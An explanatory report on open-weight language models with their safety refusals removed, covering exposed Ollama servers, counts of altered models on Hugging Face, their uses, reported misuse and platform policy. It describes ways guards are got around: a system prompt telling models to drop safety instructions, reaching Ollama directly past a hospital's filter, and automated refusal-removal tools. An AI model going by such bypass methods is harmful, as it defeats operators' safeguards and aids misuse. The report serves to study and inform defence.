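Ollama is a popular free program for running language models. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a search for exposed servers by a security research group and the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days they recorded 175,108 servers in 130 countries.

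That total includes every server seen at any point in the period, and far fewer were running on a typical day. About 36% appeared only once, and some of those may be home machines that came back under a new address. Another 13%, or about 23,000 servers, appeared more than 100 times each. They account for 76% of the 7.23 million sightings, an average of about 240 each.

At least 201 servers used a standard system prompt (text that the operator places before every conversation) telling the model to drop its safety instructions. The researchers could read prompts only on servers that disclosed them, so expressing this as a share of all 175,108 servers (0.1%) is misleading. If a tenth of the servers had disclosed their prompts, the rate among those would be about 1.1%. The prompt also isn't evidence that anyone altered the model. A safety-trained model may still refuse harmful requests when given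 this prompt, and the prompt is unnecessary if the model doesn't refuse them anyway.

The fact that a server is reachable doesn't show that anyone has misused it. SentinelLABS warns that strangers could use these servers to generate spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, but doesn't report how many servers this happened to. The scan also missed private laptops, servers behind a firewall (such as a properly configured hospital server), and servers running other software, such as vLLM.

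An exposed server is a serious problem for an operator that uses guards. Suppose the hospital's text filter checks messages from the patients' web page, but Ollama on the same server also accepts requests from anywhere. A stranger can bypass the filter by contacting Ollama directly, without the administrator's password or a cleverly worded prompt. An internal monitor built into the serving software would still check the request. Nearly half the servers in the scan advertised models that can use tools, for example to run code or query other systems, so a stranger might be able to do more than obtain text.

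Intruders can also exploit software flaws. In 2026, a memory-leak flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, exposed self-hosted models' data. A guard that checks requests and replies does not protect against this, so the operator has to install the fix.

### How many altered models there are

Hugging Face is the largest site for sharing open-weight models, and several groups have tried to count the models there that have been modified to remove refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, based on uploaders' labels. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

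Two research teams searched more widely. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs collected candidate models by keyword and used GPT-5 to sort them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead traced how models were related. A model probably lacks safeguards, whatever its name, if its description says that it descends from a model without them or that refusals were removed from its training data.

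| Count | Period | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Models without safeguards, including copies and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
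| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models labelled as having safeguards removed | Over 6,500 |

The totals differ mainly because of copies. People made an average of 2.4 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers, for each original model that 10a Labs found. Copies also make up about three quarters of Lin and colleagues' total. Only 548 of their 11,598 models were made by abliteration, and most of the rest were copies, mergers and fine-tuned models.

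All these numbers are small compared with the whole site. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. The altered models that 10a Labs found, including copies and merged models, make up about 0.5% of that total, although the share among language models is presumably higher. If 0.5% of uploads were altered, about 4% of the flags from Hurtado's audit would be correct.

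A model's label is also poor evidence of its behaviour. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 models that they had classed as lacking safeguards. These models answered 69% of the prompts without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for 22 models classed as having safeguards. The models classed as lacking safeguards therefore still refused about three times in ten. A count based on labels would also miss any unlabelled model that has lost its refusals. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgments, so the error rate of its count is unknown.

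The growth is more credible than any of the totals. 10a Labs found about 89 new original models per month before November 2025, when a tool that automates refusal removal came into use, and about 338 per month afterwards. More people can now alter a model without understanding how it works.

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Ten models account for 47% of that total. The most popular, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that its developer released without safety training. Most people who downloaded it were probably not looking for a model that would help with crime, and the download figures don't show how many were.

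### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend one of these models, which gives some idea of what developers want from them. General chatbots made up 37% of the projects, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

10a Labs classed 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning they were meant for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues had earlier found 229 such projects. Two security professionals read through them and judged only 14 (6%) to be malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. Lin and colleagues describe most of the others as harmless tools for private use.

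The two samples come from different dates, but I suspect their definitions matter more. A program that breaks into computers may be a criminal's tool or a tester's, and it is often hard to tell which from its description. The projects in the later sample averaged only about seven "stars" (a GitHub user's way of marking a project as interesting), so many may have hardly any users.

Some businesses sell access to altered models as a hosted service, so customers don't need a powerful computer or technical skill. 10a Labs describes one company that commissioned an altered model from a well-known producer and charges for its use. Volunteers then published 73 repackaged copies of that model. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on models without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some sites in more than one category.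 About 71% charged for use.

These companies have the same control over their customers as any other host, even if the model never refuses. Using that control is a business decision, and some advertise that they set no limits.

### Legitimate uses

A safety-trained model may refuse to help security testers, who need to write the same kinds of code as attackers. The head of the AI security company Alice told NPR that altered models are useful for security research and catching criminals. A scientist at NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre in Nebraska, said police could use the models to simulate possible attacks.

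Mistaken refusals give hospitals and other ordinary users a reason to want such models too. In Lin and colleagues' collection, 413 model descriptions mentioned offensive security and 390 mentioned medical advice or anatomy, but 3,446 mentioned sexual role-play. Professional work is therefore one reason people make these models, but not the main one.

The developer of one removal tool argues more generally that a model is a tool for finding information, much like a search engine, and that a few large companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask it. He also fears that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. This is a serious argument against letting companies set all the limits, but it doesn't show that there should be none. Andy Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

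### Documented misuse

There is little evidence of actual harm. NPR calls its examples anecdotal. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. A user on a crime forum who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a removal tool. Several people on X said they had made pornography with altered models. None of these reports establishes that an attack or a fraud followed.

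Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. About 20 promoted applications, and most of the rest gave advice on building one. These listings show that criminals are interested and that some teach others, but an advertisement is weak evidence that the product works or that anyone bought it.

The most concrete case is a paid role-play website with more than 14,000 active users. Lin and colleagues identified two of its models as altered models that the site had renamed. According to press reports, the site offered role-play involving child sexual abuse. It had rules against such material and began removing it, but some users found ways around the rules.

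Beyond that, no public report appears to trace a physical attack, a theft or a break-in to a particular altered model. Officials have described the danger in stronger terms. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reports that NCITE told members of Congress at an April briefing that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safeguards. NCITE (2026) published an account of a further demonstration in September. A demonstration proves that a model will produce dangerous text, which laboratory work had already shown, but it doesn't measure how many extremists use one.

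The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because a model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. Investigators would usually have to find the model on the offender's machine or hear about it from the offender. Suppose altered models had helped with 50 crimes, and each crime had a 1% chance of becoming publicly linked to the model. The chance of seeing no linked case would be

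0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

So the public record would probably be as empty as it is now. If the chance of a link were 10%, the chance of an empty record would be about 0.5%. Nobody knows the real chance of a link, but it is probably low for a scam email and higher for a terrorist attack, after which police search everything the attacker owned.

Tracing a case to an altered model would not show how much the alteration mattered. Investigators would also need to know whether the original model would have refused and whether the offender could have found the same help elsewhere. Michigan Public notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan violence.

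The potential for harm is growing as open-weight models become more capable. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Harm recorded in 2024 or 2025, when the available models were much weaker, is therefore a poor guide to the next few years.

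### Where the sharing sites draw the line

Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Lin and colleagues treat models without safeguards in general as violations of the site's policy. Stokel-Walker reads the policy more narrowly, because removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily mean designing it for an attack. The narrower reading fits the company's behaviour better, because thousands of these models remain on the site under searchable labels.

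In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered version from the same uploader stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. So did other uploaders' models that were advertised for attacks. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed the first model and not the others.

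According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their work to make certain kinds of illegal material. Enforcement has depended largely on users' reports. In Lin and colleagues' data, only 16.5% of the models without safeguards carried the site's content warning. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges that openness lets more people examine and improve AI but gives the company less control over risk.

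GitHub faces the same problem with code. It allows material that serves both attack and defence because security researchers learn from it, and it assumes good intentions. When GitHub judges an AI project, it considers the context, including how the project is configured and marketed.

Rules about a model's purpose protect legitimate researchers, but an uploader can evade them by changing the description, because the weights behave the same under a neutral name. A rule against all altered models would be harder to evade this way, but the site would need a reliable way to identify them, and the rule would also remove the copies that security testers use.

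Removing a model also does little to remove its copies. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other sites. Three accounts had made half of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data. One of them later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of that account's models are still in circulation. The researchers suggest that acting against the few big repackagers would reduce supply more than acting against the many people who alter models. It might for a while, but much of the repackaging is automated, so others could take over.

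Takedowns may still deter people who would not go to much trouble. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can strip a model themselves, but that this is different from offering a stripped model to everybody. 10a Labs' figures on applications fit that view. The number of new projects began to climb in mid-2025, months before the automated removal tool appeared and while ready-to-run copies were becoming easier to get through Ollama. Of the projects, 43% mention Ollama and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The timing suggests that a small obstacle would put some people off, though it doesn't prove that convenience caused the growth.

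### Proposals for developers and hosts

Some counter-terrorism specialists want developers to try removing a model's refusals before releasing it, and to publish the results. If the refusals could be removed and the model was highly capable, the developer would restrict or cancel the release. The specialists still consider open-weight models valuable for privacy and for countries that can't build their own.

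The result of the first half of that test is fairly predictable, since tampering worked on all 21 models in the TamperBench study. Developers would learn more by measuring what the model can do after tampering, as Dombrowski and colleagues did.

The same specialists want to impose duties on everyone between the developer and the user, including model-sharing sites and companies that rent out computing power or access to models. The rental companies could check customers who run altered models on a large scale. This is more practical than policing downloads because these companies have customer accounts and payment records.
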